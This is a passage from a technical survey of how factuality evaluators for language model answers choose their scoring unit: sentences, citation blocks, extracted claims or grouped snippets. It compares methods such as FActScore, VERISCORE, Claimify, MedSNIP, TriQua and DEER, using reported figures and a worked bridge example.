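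The marked words aren't always enough for a judge to check. Another example links only "three fundamental laws" in a sentence about how Newton described motion. A source can't support or contradict that phrase alone, so the judge needs the rest of the sentence. The marks also show only which words the model linked to a source, which may differ from what the source supports. A system could improve its score by linking only the safest words in each sentence, unless the evaluator also counts unlinked claims.

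## Extracting claims with a language model

Unlike the rules for deciding how much text a citation covers, claim extraction changes the answer's wording. The evaluator scores a list of rewritten statements instead of the original text. This lets the evaluator judge parts of a sentence separately and check answers that cite nothing, but it also adds a step that can go wrong before the evaluator looks at the evidence.

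### From an answer to a score

The procedure usually adds a rewriting step to the splitting, searching and judging described earlier. A model lists the statements in the answer, often working one sentence at a time, and then it or another model rewrites each statement to make sense alone. The evaluator then searches for evidence, judges each statement and averages the verdicts.

If an answer yields $T$ claims and $S$ of them have support, its factual precision is $P = S/T$. A model could get a perfect score by making one safe claim, so several methods also reward quantity. They set a target number of claims, $K$, usually the median across the answers they are scoring, and combine precision with a kind of recall:

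$$R_K = \min(1, S/K), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

The definition of this recall, which doesn't involve citations, varies between papers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula above, which counts only supported claims toward the target, while *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts all claims. If the target is 20 and an answer makes 20 claims, 10 of them supported, its $F_1$ is 50% under the first definition and 67% under the second.

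### *FActScore*, SAFE and *VERISCORE*

*FActScore*, Min and colleagues' method for biographies, checks every piece of information in the text, which takes a lot of work. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) report 26 to 41 facts in biographies of 110 to 150 words. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. Amatya and colleagues also think the extraction method is too specific to biographies for use on other subjects.

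SAFE, from 2024, extended the procedure to other subjects and used Google Search for evidence. It also added two steps after extraction, rewriting vague references and removing claims that are irrelevant to the question.

*VERISCORE*, from the same year, extracts only claims that a source could confirm or refute, so it skips opinions, advice and hypotheticals. Its extractor receives the surrounding text and can resolve references while extracting claims, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Its developers left out a relevance check, arguing that SAFE's check removed many verifiable claims.

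Dropping the relevance check lets off-topic claims count as supported, and Amatya and colleagues measured how often this happens. They retrained models with five methods meant to make them more factual and scored the long answers with *VERISCORE*. When they asked one of the trained models for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it produced a disclaimer that it had no information about him and a description of garden designers in general. *VERISCORE* counted statements such as "Garden designers consider the climate when designing gardens" as supported. About two fifths of the long answers contained at least one claim that was supported but off the subject.

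When the researchers had a model remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on other factual questions. But the filter removed too many claims. Two of the researchers labeled a sample, and where their labels matched, they agreed with 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The objection to SAFE's relevance check therefore seems to have some basis, although leaving out the check lets a model gain credit for padding.

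### The bridge answer as six claims

The table judges each of the six claims in the bridge answer against the citation that follows it.

| Claim | Sentence | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | s2 | A | supported |
| The bridge closed for repairs in 1987. | s3 | A | supported |
| The bridge reopened in 1989. | s3 | A | unsupported |
| Traffic on the bridge rose after it reopened in 1989. | s4 | B | supported |
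| The bridge carried 40,000 vehicles a day by 1995. | s5 | B | supported |
| The bridge's 1995 load was twice its 1980 load. | s5 | B | supported |

The score is 5 of 6, or 83%, compared with 17% under ALCE and 50% with blocks.

This result depends on which source the evaluator assigns to each claim. A source that supports the traffic claim as worded also implies that the bridge reopened in 1989, so an evaluator who judged every claim against both sources could pass all six.

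### What claims show that sentences don't

The best argument for extraction is that it can locate an error inside a sentence. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a summary sentence says that airlines consider both weather and labor problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the interview it summarizes, the expert accepts that airlines can't control the weather and disputes only the part about labor. A judge of the whole sentence can report only that it fails. Extraction splits the sentence into four claims, and only the claim that experts disagree about the weather fails, so a writer can fix the error without rereading the interview.

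Splitting also reduces the need for a "partial support" label, which judges agree on least. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) includes an example claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, but the evidence confirms only that he is the CEO. If the statement is split into three claims, one passes and two fail.

Extraction also works on text without citations, such as a ChatGPT biography that would score zero under ALCE. Short claims may make better search queries than long sentences that cover several subjects.

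### Four ways to get the claims wrong

These advantages depend on the list of claims matching the answer. The table shows how one plausible extraction error of each kind affects the bridge answer's score of 5 of 6.

| Error | What the model writes | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted claim | Nothing about the reopening | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Invented detail | "The bridge closed for structural repairs in 1987." | 4 of 6 (67%) |
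| Lost context | "The bridge carried 40,000 vehicles a day." | 4 of 6 (67%) if a search finds only counts from other years |
| Duplicate | "Repairs closed the bridge in 1987," as well as the original claim | 6 of 7 (86%) |

All four kinds of error occur in practice. *VERISCORE* extracted no claims to check from a letter that quoted Admiral Chester Nimitz, apparently because the letter was in JSON, a data format. In another case from Rajendhran and colleagues, an answer about crossing a rainforest warned that unpredictable weather can bring sudden rainstorms. *VERISCORE* rewrote this as "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms", which the answer never said, and lowered the answer's score by marking the claim unsupported.

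Wang and colleagues give an example of lost context. An answer about Canada says that Elizabeth II is also queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms. If the extracted claim omits Canada, "other" has no meaning, and a judge could reasonably expect a total of either 15 or 16 realms.

Duplicates are difficult to remove because they rarely match word for word. Amatya and colleagues found that *VERISCORE* had credited one biography twice for calling its subject a community leader, because the second version said "an community leader". Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, deleted exact duplicates among claims from the same sentence, which removed only 0.6% of 73,681 claims. People notice many more duplicates than that. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), three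 annotators rated claims from 25 answers and scored the lists produced with the *FActScore* prompt near zero for avoiding repetition. That prompt also produced trivial claims, such as that 12 February 2025 is a date. Such claims nearly always pass, so they raise the score without improving the answer.

### Measuring the quality of a claim list

Metropolitansky and Larson propose three tests for extracted claims, including entailment and coverage. Under entailment, each claim must follow from the source sentence and its context, which rules out invented details. Coverage requires the list of claims to include everything checkable in the sentence and leave out what isn't. For a sentence about the "iconic" American flag with 50 stars and 13 stripes, the list should include the two numbers but not "iconic".

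The third test checks whether a claim has lost important context. In one example, a sentence says that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own, but a search might find Smith opposing the regulation of healthcare or AI. The test has a model write a fuller version of the claim that includes the podcast and its subject, then searches for evidence on each version separately. If the verdicts differ, the missing context mattered. By the same logic, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency is acceptable, because only one court fits.

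A claim can fail the test even when the verdicts match. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" would fail if it were judged supported because of a page about a building architect named John Miller, since the original sentence described Stephen Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies.

Metropolitansky and Larson also built an extraction method, Claimify, which works in three stages:

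1. It drops sentences with nothing to check and trims uncheckable parts from the others.
2. It looks for ambiguity and decides whether the context resolves it. If not, it discards the whole sentence.
3. It splits what remains into claims and puts any inferred context in square brackets, so that a reader can see what the model added.

One evaluation compared Claimify with three other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for every method. The DnD method splits and rewrites each sentence with a single prompt.

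| Method | Claims tested for entailment | Entailed | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details kept out | Passed the context test (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| *VERISCORE* | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |

The largest differences are in coverage. *VERISCORE* almost never includes an uncheckable detail, but it misses 44% of the checkable ones. SAFE misses far fewer but includes about three quarters of the uncheckable ones. A *VERISCORE* result therefore covers little more than half of an answer's checkable content. It still represents the whole answer if the missed details are about as accurate as the rest, but they may not be.

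The methods differ much less on the context test. In the published breakdown, the short and full versions of a claim got different verdicts in 11.5% to 13.0% of cases with Google, whichever method produced the claim. Some of these differences may come from the search, since two searches for the same claim can return different pages. Even so, verdicts that change for about one claim in eight are a substantial source of error.

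Claimify had the best balance overall, but its developers, Metropolitansky and Larson, designed the tests and wrote the grading prompts. GPT-4o did both the extraction and most of the grading. They checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with the grades, for instance on 75 of 80 entailment verdicts.

Discarding ambiguous sentences is a reasonable way to avoid false accusations, but more doubtful when scoring models. In one example, a sentence names two companies and two fields where AI has brought progress, clean energy and farming, but it is unclear which company worked in which field. If the context doesn't resolve the ambiguity, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. A model that writes vaguely could therefore have fewer of its claims checked.

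### How people and models split sentences

Two lists of claims extracted from the same sentence can differ even when neither contains an outright mistake. Wang and colleagues compared claims from ChatGPT with claims from human annotators for 277 sentences that contained something worth checking. The number of claims differed for 66 sentences, or 24%. ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 cases and fewer in 18. For the other 211 sentences, the wording was similar, with a word overlap of 0.88.

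The true disagreement is probably larger, because the annotators edited ChatGPT's list instead of writing their own, and editors tend to leave an acceptable split alone. The sample was also small, with 94 answers, most chosen because they seemed likely to contain errors.

One difficulty is that splitting a statement into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York banned plastic bags", which contains a claim about each state but also implies that at least one state has a ban and that California exists. They therefore leave claim size out of their tests. Claim size still affects precision, because a correct statement that a model splits into five claims counts five times as much as one it leaves whole.

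### The same answer, scored twice

A model may also split the same text differently from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues ran *VERISCORE* twice on the same answers, they got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

This figure shows that the lists are unstable, but it doesn't measure how much the scores change, so the problem may be less serious than it sounds. The untrained model's biographies averaged about 28 claims, and a single change makes two lists different. If each claim had a 97% chance of coming out the same, independently of the others, a list of 28 would be identical only about 43% of the time.

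Answers with no claims cause a larger problem. FAITH, one of the five training methods, taught the model to give extremely short answers, which averaged only 0.1 claims each on a set of general factual questions. *VERISCORE* gives zero precision to an answer without claims. FAITH's average precision was 0.101 under this rule and 0.781 when Amatya and colleagues excluded the empty answers, which implies that only about 13% of its answers contained a claim. The untrained model scored 0.618 under the original rule, so FAITH can look very poor or very good depending on how empty answers are scored.

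The target number of claims, $K$, has a smaller but similar effect. $K$ is a median, so it depends on which other models are in the comparison. For the untrained model's biographies, $F_1@K$ falls from 0.442 to 0.331 as $K$ rises from 5 to 29, although the answers and verdicts stay the same.

The evidence used to check claims affects measured precision even more. When the researchers replaced web search results with the subject's Wikipedia article, the untrained model's precision on biographies fell from 0.351 to 0.140. Automatic search often fails to confirm true claims, which then get the same label as false ones. In *Factcheck-Bench*, the annotators could not settle 222 of 661 claims from the evidence the system had found, and had to search for themselves. They then judged 125 true and 76 false, and left the rest undecided.

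To check *VERISCORE*'s verdicts, two members of Amatya's team labeled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 of them were not claims at all. *VERISCORE* sometimes extracts bare song titles, for example, and marks them as supported. Where the two people agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim, they confirmed 97% of *VERISCORE*'s "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. If those rates held generally, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57%. This estimate is rough, because the sample contained equal numbers of each label and the rates leave out claims on which the two people disagreed, but it suggests that *VERISCORE* is too strict.

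### Does splitting improve the verdicts?

Tang and colleagues tested whether a judge makes fewer mistakes on short claims than on long sentences. They used a benchmark that combines ten datasets, each with human verdicts on whether a document supports a statement. In nine of the datasets, they split each statement into individual facts, typically two to four, and counted a statement as supported only if the judge found every fact supported. They did not split the tenth because it already consisted of single facts.

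Splitting statements raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6%. For seven smaller models built for fact-checking, the change ranged from −3.3 to +1.2 points. Splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four, depending on the dataset. Tang and colleagues concluded that evaluators shouldn't split statements until it clearly improves accuracy.

The result may be flat because splitting makes each decision easier but requires more decisions. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, a fully supported sentence with four claims passes only about 81% of the time ($0.95^4$). But an unsupported sentence also has more chances to fail, so splitting could raise or lower overall accuracy.

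The test covered only statements that came with their documents. Tang and colleagues note that an evaluator who has to search for evidence may still need to split statements. They also found no benefit from rewriting sentences so that they stand alone, but they expect this step to matter when a system uses the sentence as a search query.

Earlier evidence is ambiguous too. *Factcheck-Bench* cites the 2023 benchmark FELM as showing that judges tend to find more errors in claims than in sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson cite FELM among work suggesting that finer splitting doesn't consistently help.

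### The best size depends on the judge

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for these mixed results. They merged single facts from the *FActScore* data into claims of two, four, eight and sixteen facts, then gave the claims to small models acting as judges, some with passages retrieved from Wikipedia and some without. With the passages, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident on single facts, an older Llama model on pairs, and a fine-tuned T5 model on groups of four.

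Confidence is the gap between the probabilities the judge assigns to "true" and "false". It correlated strongly with accuracy in this data (0.88), but the two are not the same. Lu and colleagues trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim further, using the judge's confidence as the reward. On two-fact and four-fact claims from PerplexityAI, this improved accuracy by an average of 12 points over existing prompts.

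Retrieved passages raised the judge's confidence on claims from ChatGPT without a matching gain in accuracy. Lu and colleagues call the improvement in accuracy negligible, but on four-fact claims accuracy was lower with the passages (65%) than with the four baseline prompts (81% to 89%).

Magomere and colleagues trained an extractor on a broader reward that combines the judge's accuracy with a checklist for claim quality. They compared it with earlier methods across six settings, mostly using the same judge. Macro-F1 averages a judge's performance on supported and unsupported text, so a judge can't score well by passing everything.

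| Extraction method | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* prompt | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| *VERISCORE* prompt | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| Lu and colleagues' trained splitter | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained extractor | 8.1 | 71.8% |

The methods that split moderately did best, although they differ in more than the number of claims. Magomere and colleagues also took some of the figures for the two prompts from an earlier paper. With the splitter from Lu and colleagues, which split too little, the judge recognized 94% of the supported long Copilot answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones, perhaps because a search on a long claim rarely turns up evidence against one detail in it.

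Training made a modest difference. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.2% with only a prompt, and a model 50 times larger scored 71.1%. With a different judge, the trained extractor's macro-F1 was lower in five of the six settings, which may be due to the new judge, a poorer match between extractor and judge, or both. The comparison also omits the simplest alternative, giving the judge the whole sentence, so it shows which kinds of extraction work better but not whether extraction is worth the extra step.

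### One model call instead of about sixty

Extracting and checking claims can be slow. Rajendhran and colleagues calculate that an average answer in their data has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims. For an answer of that size, *VERISCORE* calls a model 14 times to extract the claims, runs 23 searches and calls a model another 23 times to judge the claims. This takes about 100 seconds.

*VERIFASTSCORE* reverses the usual order by searching before it extracts claims, using each sentence of the answer as a query. It joins the search results into one text, about 4,000 tokens long on average, and gives this to a model together with the answer. In a single call, the model extracts the claims and labels each one as supported or unsupported. Rajendhran and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for this task on *VERISCORE*'s output for about 9,000 answers.

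The *VERIFASTSCORE* paper reports that its method is 6.6 times as fast as *VERISCORE* overall and 9.9 times as fast without the searches. The average times in the paper give a smaller overall gain. *VERISCORE* took 21.4 seconds to search and 83.0 seconds to run its models, a total of 104.4 seconds. *VERIFASTSCORE* took 13.5 seconds to search and 9.5 seconds to run its model, a total of 23.0 seconds, which is about 4.5 times as fast. The higher figures may be averages of the speedup on each answer, which would explain the difference.

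*VERIFASTSCORE*'s scores correlate with *VERISCORE*'s at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for the average scores of a dozen models. The two methods agree less well on individual claims. *VERIFASTSCORE* reproduced 66% of *VERISCORE*'s claims with the same verdict and 17.6% with a different one, and it missed 15%. It therefore seems good enough for ranking models but less reliable for finding the errors in a single answer.

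Training was necessary at the time because GPT-4o, prompted with a few examples, reached a correlation of only 0.33 and found no claims in 29% of the answers. A current model might well do the task without special training.

These figures measure agreement with *VERISCORE*, not whether the verdicts are right. One of the researchers also read 401 claims that the new method had extracted from 21 answers. None was invented, but the method had missed claims in 29% of the answers. Even a perfect copy of *VERISCORE* would miss many claims, because the original covered only 56% of the checkable details in Metropolitansky and Larson's test.

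## Grouping dependent claims into larger units

Claim extraction works best when each claim makes sense on its own. Many claims depend on an earlier statement, and separating the two can change what the judge checks. Several methods from 2026 define the unit by meaning instead of by punctuation or citation markers. Some keep dependent statements together, and others split them but preserve the link.

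### What a claim can depend on

Claims that depend on a pronoun are the easiest to repair. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on splitting sentences into claims, uses the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize. Splitting it at "and" produces "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. A program flags the pronoun and inserts Einstein's name.

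A judge may need a number from elsewhere to check a comparison. If a source gives only a bridge's 1980 load of 20,000 vehicles a day, the judge can't confirm that the 1995 load was twice as high without the 1995 figure.

Reasons and conditions are harder to preserve. Suppose the bridge answer included the sentence "Traffic rose because the repairs added a lane". An extractor could split this into "Traffic rose" and "The repairs added a lane". Both claims could be true even if traffic rose for another reason, and the answer would still get full marks because neither claim includes the causal link.

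Conclusions can lose their meaning completely when extracted as separate claims. For example, one claim extracted from a set of medical answers is "Option B is the correct answer", which a judge can't check without the earlier sentence that recommends the drug clozapine.

### How *MedSNIP* groups claims

That example comes from *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which groups related claims into units called snippets. A snippet is larger than a single claim, which the paper calls an atom, and smaller than a whole answer. If someone who read only one claim would not have enough information to check it, *MedSNIP* groups it with the claims that supply what is missing.

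They merge claims in three situations:

- **Lists about one subject.** "The factors include the individual's age" means little without the statement that a safe dose of Advil depends on several factors.
- **Causes and conditions.** One answer reserves clozapine for patients who have already failed two other drugs, then says which types those must be.
- **Conclusions and their premises.** A recommended treatment stays with the diagnosis behind it.

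Claims stay separate if they are complete facts, if the topic changes, or if they give distinct facts about the same subject. A false claim among true ones also stays separate, so that it doesn't cause the true claims to fail.

The benchmark has 276 medical answers, 140 to short consumer questions and 136 to exam-style cases with a patient history. Physicians had already marked 5,755 claims in these answers as true or false. Six annotators with backgrounds in biomedical language processing grouped the claims into 2,524 snippets and rewrote each snippet to stand alone. The median snippet has two claims, and 970 snippets have only one. The annotators agreed fairly well on the boundaries (an adjusted Rand index of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

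Each snippet was labeled twice, once as a general statement and once for the patient in the question. The labels differ for 124 snippets, or 4.9%. For example, a two-week trial of clozapine might be reasonable in general but too short for a particular patient.

In the automatic version, a model either extracts single claims and then groups them, which takes two calls, or writes snippets directly from the sentences in one call.

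### How accurately models judged snippets

Iqbal and colleagues asked six models whether each unit was true, without giving them any evidence or the rest of the answer. The table gives F1 on false units, which combines the share of false units the model identified with the share of its "false" verdicts that were right. GPT-5.4 wrote the automatic snippets.

| Judge | Single claims | Human snippets | Automatic, grouped | Automatic, direct |
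|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.321 | 0.431 | 0.429 | 0.418 |
| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.301 | 0.317 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.340 | 0.389 | 0.350 | 0.377 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.330 | 0.366 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.235 | 0.280 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.238 | 0.278 | 0.201 | 0.212 |

All six models scored higher on human snippets than on single claims, and the difference was statistically significant for the first four. With automatic snippets, only GPT-5.4 improved significantly.

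The gains on human snippets are hard to interpret because false units are more common among snippets than among claims. The physicians marked 6.5% of claims in the consumer answers and 10.0% in the exam-style answers as false, while 13.6% of snippets are false. F1 on false units rises with their share, even if the judge gets no better. A judge that catches 60% of false units and wrongly rejects 20% of true ones has an F1 of 0.31 if 8% of units are false and 0.42 if 13.6% are. This difference of 0.11 is about the size of GPT-5.4's gain. The annotators could also see the physicians' labels while grouping, so they could isolate false claims in a way that an automatic method can't.

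Rewording also explains part of the gain. When Iqbal and colleagues reworded each claim to stand alone without grouping it, GPT-5.4 recovered 94% of the gain on claims the annotators had kept separate, but only 26% on claims they had merged. The researchers attribute the other 74% to grouping. Some of that 74% may come from the higher share of false units after merging, since rewording alone doesn't change that share.

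Two other datasets, HealthFC (health claims) and MedHallu (short answers), avoid this problem because each health claim or answer gets one verdict, however many units it contains. The health claim or answer counts as false if the judge rejects any of its units. When each unit was a single claim, the judges' F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.69 on HealthFC and from 0.47 to 0.69 on MedHallu. The table shows how much automatic snippets raised or lowered these scores.

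| Judge | HealthFC, grouped | HealthFC, direct | MedHallu, grouped | MedHallu, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.000 | +0.021 | +0.026 | +0.027 |
| GPT-4o | +0.021 | +0.047 | +0.009 | +0.020 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.018 | +0.026 | +0.027 | +0.036 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.002 | +0.009 | +0.004 | +0.013 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.025 | −0.020 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.014 | −0.002 | +0.062 | +0.085 |

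Most of these gains are smaller. This is partly expected because the texts are short and contain little to group. The median length is 11 words in HealthFC and 29 in MedHallu, compared with 244 in the main benchmark.

### Where snippets did worse

Grouped automatic snippets scored below single claims for four of the six judges on the main benchmark, and the drop for Llama-3.3-70B was significant. These scores exclude snippets that mixed true and false claims (196 of 1,578 grouped snippets and 379 of 2,132 direct ones). Those snippets are probably the hardest to judge, but two other ways of handling them nearly always gave results in the same direction.

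Even human snippets did worse than single claims for four judges on the held-out test set, which has only 45 answers. Snippets also did worse where an answer changed topic, but 39 such cases are too few to draw a conclusion.

The advantage mostly disappeared when the judge could see the question and the whole answer. Across the three parts of the dataset, GPT-5.4 then scored between 0.475 and 0.491 on single claims and between 0.475 and 0.518 on snippets. GPT-4o scored 0.04 to 0.09 lower on snippets than on single claims in all three parts.

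For GPT-5.4, showing the whole answer therefore helped more than grouping did. That improvement is also clearer evidence that context matters, because the single claims and their labels stayed the same.

### What grouping costs

Judging fewer units is cheaper, but grouping the claims adds its own cost. The table shows how the choice of grouping model affects the cost when GPT-5.4 is the judge, compared with extracting and judging single claims.

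| Model that groups the claims | Change in total cost | Change in judging cost | Cost of extraction and grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | −34.1% | −35.3% | $0.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −24.8% | −26.0% | $0.21 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −21.3% | −22.6% | $0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −18.9% | −19.1% | $0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −8.8% | −33.3% | $5.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | +19.1% | −54.3% | $23.63 |

GPT-OSS-20B cuts the judging cost by 35.3%, and the full pipeline keeps nearly all of that saving. GPT-5.4 merges more claims and saves more on judging, but its second call costs more than that saving, so the full pipeline is 19.1% more expensive.

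With GPT-5.4 as judge, F1 was higher on snippets written directly from the sentences than on single claims, even when the cheaper GPT-OSS-20B wrote the snippets. The gain was 0.055 when GPT-OSS-20B wrote them and 0.099 when GPT-5.4 did.

Grouping reduces model calls less on short texts because there are few claims to merge. Extracting claims and then grouping them reduced total model calls by 64.7% on the main benchmark but increased them by 14.5% on MedHallu and 27.1% on HealthFC. Writing snippets directly reduced calls on all three.

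An evaluator can also group claims temporarily, while checking them. *EAVer* (2026) groups claims about the same person or thing, runs one search for the group if the model is unsure about any of them, and still gives each claim its own verdict. This saves searches, but claims about the same person may be otherwise unrelated, and a conclusion may depend on a claim about a different person or thing.

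### Keeping claims small with their context attached

As with any large unit, one wrong detail can fail a whole group of claims. To avoid this, *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) shows the judge the details together but scores them separately.

Their method represents a simple fact as a core made up of a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches any time, place, cause or condition as a qualifier. In one example, the claim is that as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. The core is "France has a population of 64.5 million", and the qualifiers are the year and the exclusion.

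The evaluator searches with the full statement, and the judge marks which parts are wrong. The core and each qualifier count as one unit, so

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{supported cores and qualifiers}}{\text{all cores and qualifiers}},$$

after removing duplicates. If only the year is wrong, the France example scores 2 of 3. As a single claim it would score zero.

This partial credit can be too generous. If an answer says a drug is safe during pregnancy when it is safe only at other times, the core claim "the drug is safe" could still earn half the marks, even though the qualifier "during pregnancy" matters most to the patient.

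Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested the method on 157 ChatGPT biographies from Min and colleagues' study. With the largest Qwen3.5 model they used, the method's scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VERISCORE and 8.5 for RefChecker, which extracts facts without qualifiers. The method had the smallest average error with all five models. When the researchers gave each fact one verdict with its qualifiers included, the error rose to 9.2 points.

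These differences are small, and the human scores were also the share of small facts that were supported, which favors a method that counts details separately. The biographies are mostly facts about one person, so they are a weak test of long chains of reasoning.

On a separate set of short claims that came with evidence, the method had an F1 of 85.9%, compared with 83.6% for *VERISCORE*. Judging the original claim without splitting it did slightly better, at 86.2%. The gap was wider with a smaller Qwen model, where the method scored 83.5% and judging the whole claim scored 87.6%. When the evidence is already available, restoring context to the pieces may be no better than leaving the claim whole.

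### Examining parts of a sentence only when needed

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from the whole sentence and examines its parts only if it seems complicated. A model first removes sentences with nothing to check. It then lists the pairs of entities that each remaining sentence connects, called elements. For example, "A discovered B in 1970" would produce a link between A and B.

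The links form a graph. If all the entities are connected and no two are more than three links apart, the judge gives the sentence one verdict. Otherwise, the judge still sees the full sentence but labels each element as supported, refuted or uncertain. The sentence fails if any element is refuted and passes if all are supported. If some are uncertain and none is refuted, a model groups the uncertain elements, rewrites them as fuller claims and searches again.

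The elements show where a problem is, but there is no partial credit because the final verdict still applies to the whole sentence. Each sentence in the bridge answer is probably simple enough to be judged as a whole.

The researchers compared the method with two claim-based methods, *VERISCORE* and FastFact, on 2,468 sentences that all three had covered, using GPT-4o-mini. Its balanced accuracy at separating supported sentences from all others was 73.8%, about the same as *VERISCORE* (74.4%) and better than FastFact (65.1%). When the judge also had to separate refuted sentences from uncertain ones, the method scored 57.1%, compared with 51.8% for *VERISCORE* and 48.0% for FastFact.

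The graph's main benefit is that fewer sentences need a second check. With GPT-4o-mini, the share fell from 58.6% to 21.4%, while balanced accuracy stayed about the same (71.3%, up from 70.5%). The graph seems only slightly better than simpler ways of choosing which sentences to split. In a test where every rule split the same share of sentences, it beat sentence length, number of entities and random choice by less than one point each.

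A graph of one sentence also can't show that the sentence's conclusion depends on a condition stated in an earlier one. The method resolves pronouns and other references before judging, but Wang, Du and colleagues acknowledge that it only partly handles reasoning across sentences.

### Tracing a claim back to its source

*DEER*, the benchmark for research reports, assigns each uncited claim that relies on earlier text the citations found in that text. A model reads the full report and extracts claims from 20 sentences at a time, recording where the earlier text is for each of these uncited claims.

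Write $C(s_i)$ for the citations in sentence $s_i$, and $R(s_i)$ for the earlier sentences that it depends on. The judge checks the claim against

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k).$$

In one example, a report cites a source for solar cells with an efficiency above 45%. A later paragraph says, without a citation, "These findings confirm the results of earlier solar-cell studies." The model links this sentence to the earlier one, and the judge checks it against the same source. The earlier sentence has to contain the citation, because the method doesn't follow a chain of uncited sentences.

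The researchers compared this with a window that assigns each claim every nearby citation. They used 131 claims that relied on earlier citations. Precision was the share of assigned citations that were correct, and recall was the share of correct citations that were assigned.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing by meaning | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Window of 5 | 68.2% | 80.2% |
| Window of 10 | 62.5% | 87.9% |
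| Window of 15 | 56.3% | 93.4% |

Tracing assigns fewer wrong citations but misses more of the right ones. Its advantage over the narrowest window is small, and the test included only claims the model had correctly recognized as dependent. With the paper's recommended model and batch size, F1 for sorting claims into types was just 67.5%, so tracing probably works less well in a full evaluation.

### What blocks lose and what they avoid

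A citation-delimited block keeps neighboring sentences together, so pronouns often stay with the nouns they refer to, and claims with their reasons, without extra work. When a citation falls between related sentences, it splits them into separate blocks, as in the Vietnam War report described earlier.

| Method | What it can recover that a block loses | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| *MedSNIP* | A reason or condition on the other side of a citation | Which of several claims in a snippet is wrong |
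| *TriQua* | Which detail of a statement is wrong | A condition stated much earlier |
| *ElementCheck* | Which part of a complex sentence is uncertain | Most dependence between sentences |
| *DEER* | A source cited earlier in the report | A source cited after the claim |

Only *DEER* addresses which citation belongs to a claim, and its method can be less accurate than the block rule. In the bridge answer, "Traffic then rose" depends on the sentence about the reopening, so the claim would probably inherit source A, which doesn't cover traffic. The block rule uses the next citation and correctly assigns source B. No citation precedes the claim that the bridge opened in 1932, so *DEER* has none to assign to it, but the block rule assigns it source A.

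All four methods need a model to draw the boundaries or links, so they can be unstable in the same way as extracted claim lists. On the same medical answers, the average number of claims per snippet ranged from 1.37 with Llama-3.1-8B to 3.37 with GPT-5.4. Citation-delimited blocks avoid this problem because ordinary code cuts the text at its citations.

An evaluator could keep that mechanical cut and let the judge read the whole answer to work out what each block means. The *MedSNIP* results suggest that whether this helps depends on the judge. Seeing the whole answer raised GPT-5.4's F1 on single claims by at least 0.13 in every part of the dataset, but lowered GPT-4o's in two of the three parts, including from 0.382 to 0.222 on the test set.

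## How the unit changes the score, its uncertainty and its cost

The bridge answer gets a different score with each unit, although its text and sources stay the same.

| Unit | Passes | Score | Text without a claim | Text credited to a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 of 6 | 17% | fails | its own sentence |
| Claim sentence | 1 of 4 | 25% | excluded | its own sentence |
| Block | 1 of 2 | 50% | joins a block, or excluded at the end | everything since the previous citation |
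| Extracted claim | 5 of 6 | 83% | excluded | every claim since the previous citation |

Changing one rule at a time shows where the gap between 17% and 83% comes from.

| Step | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every sentence, and credit a citation only to its own sentence | 1 of 6 | 17% |
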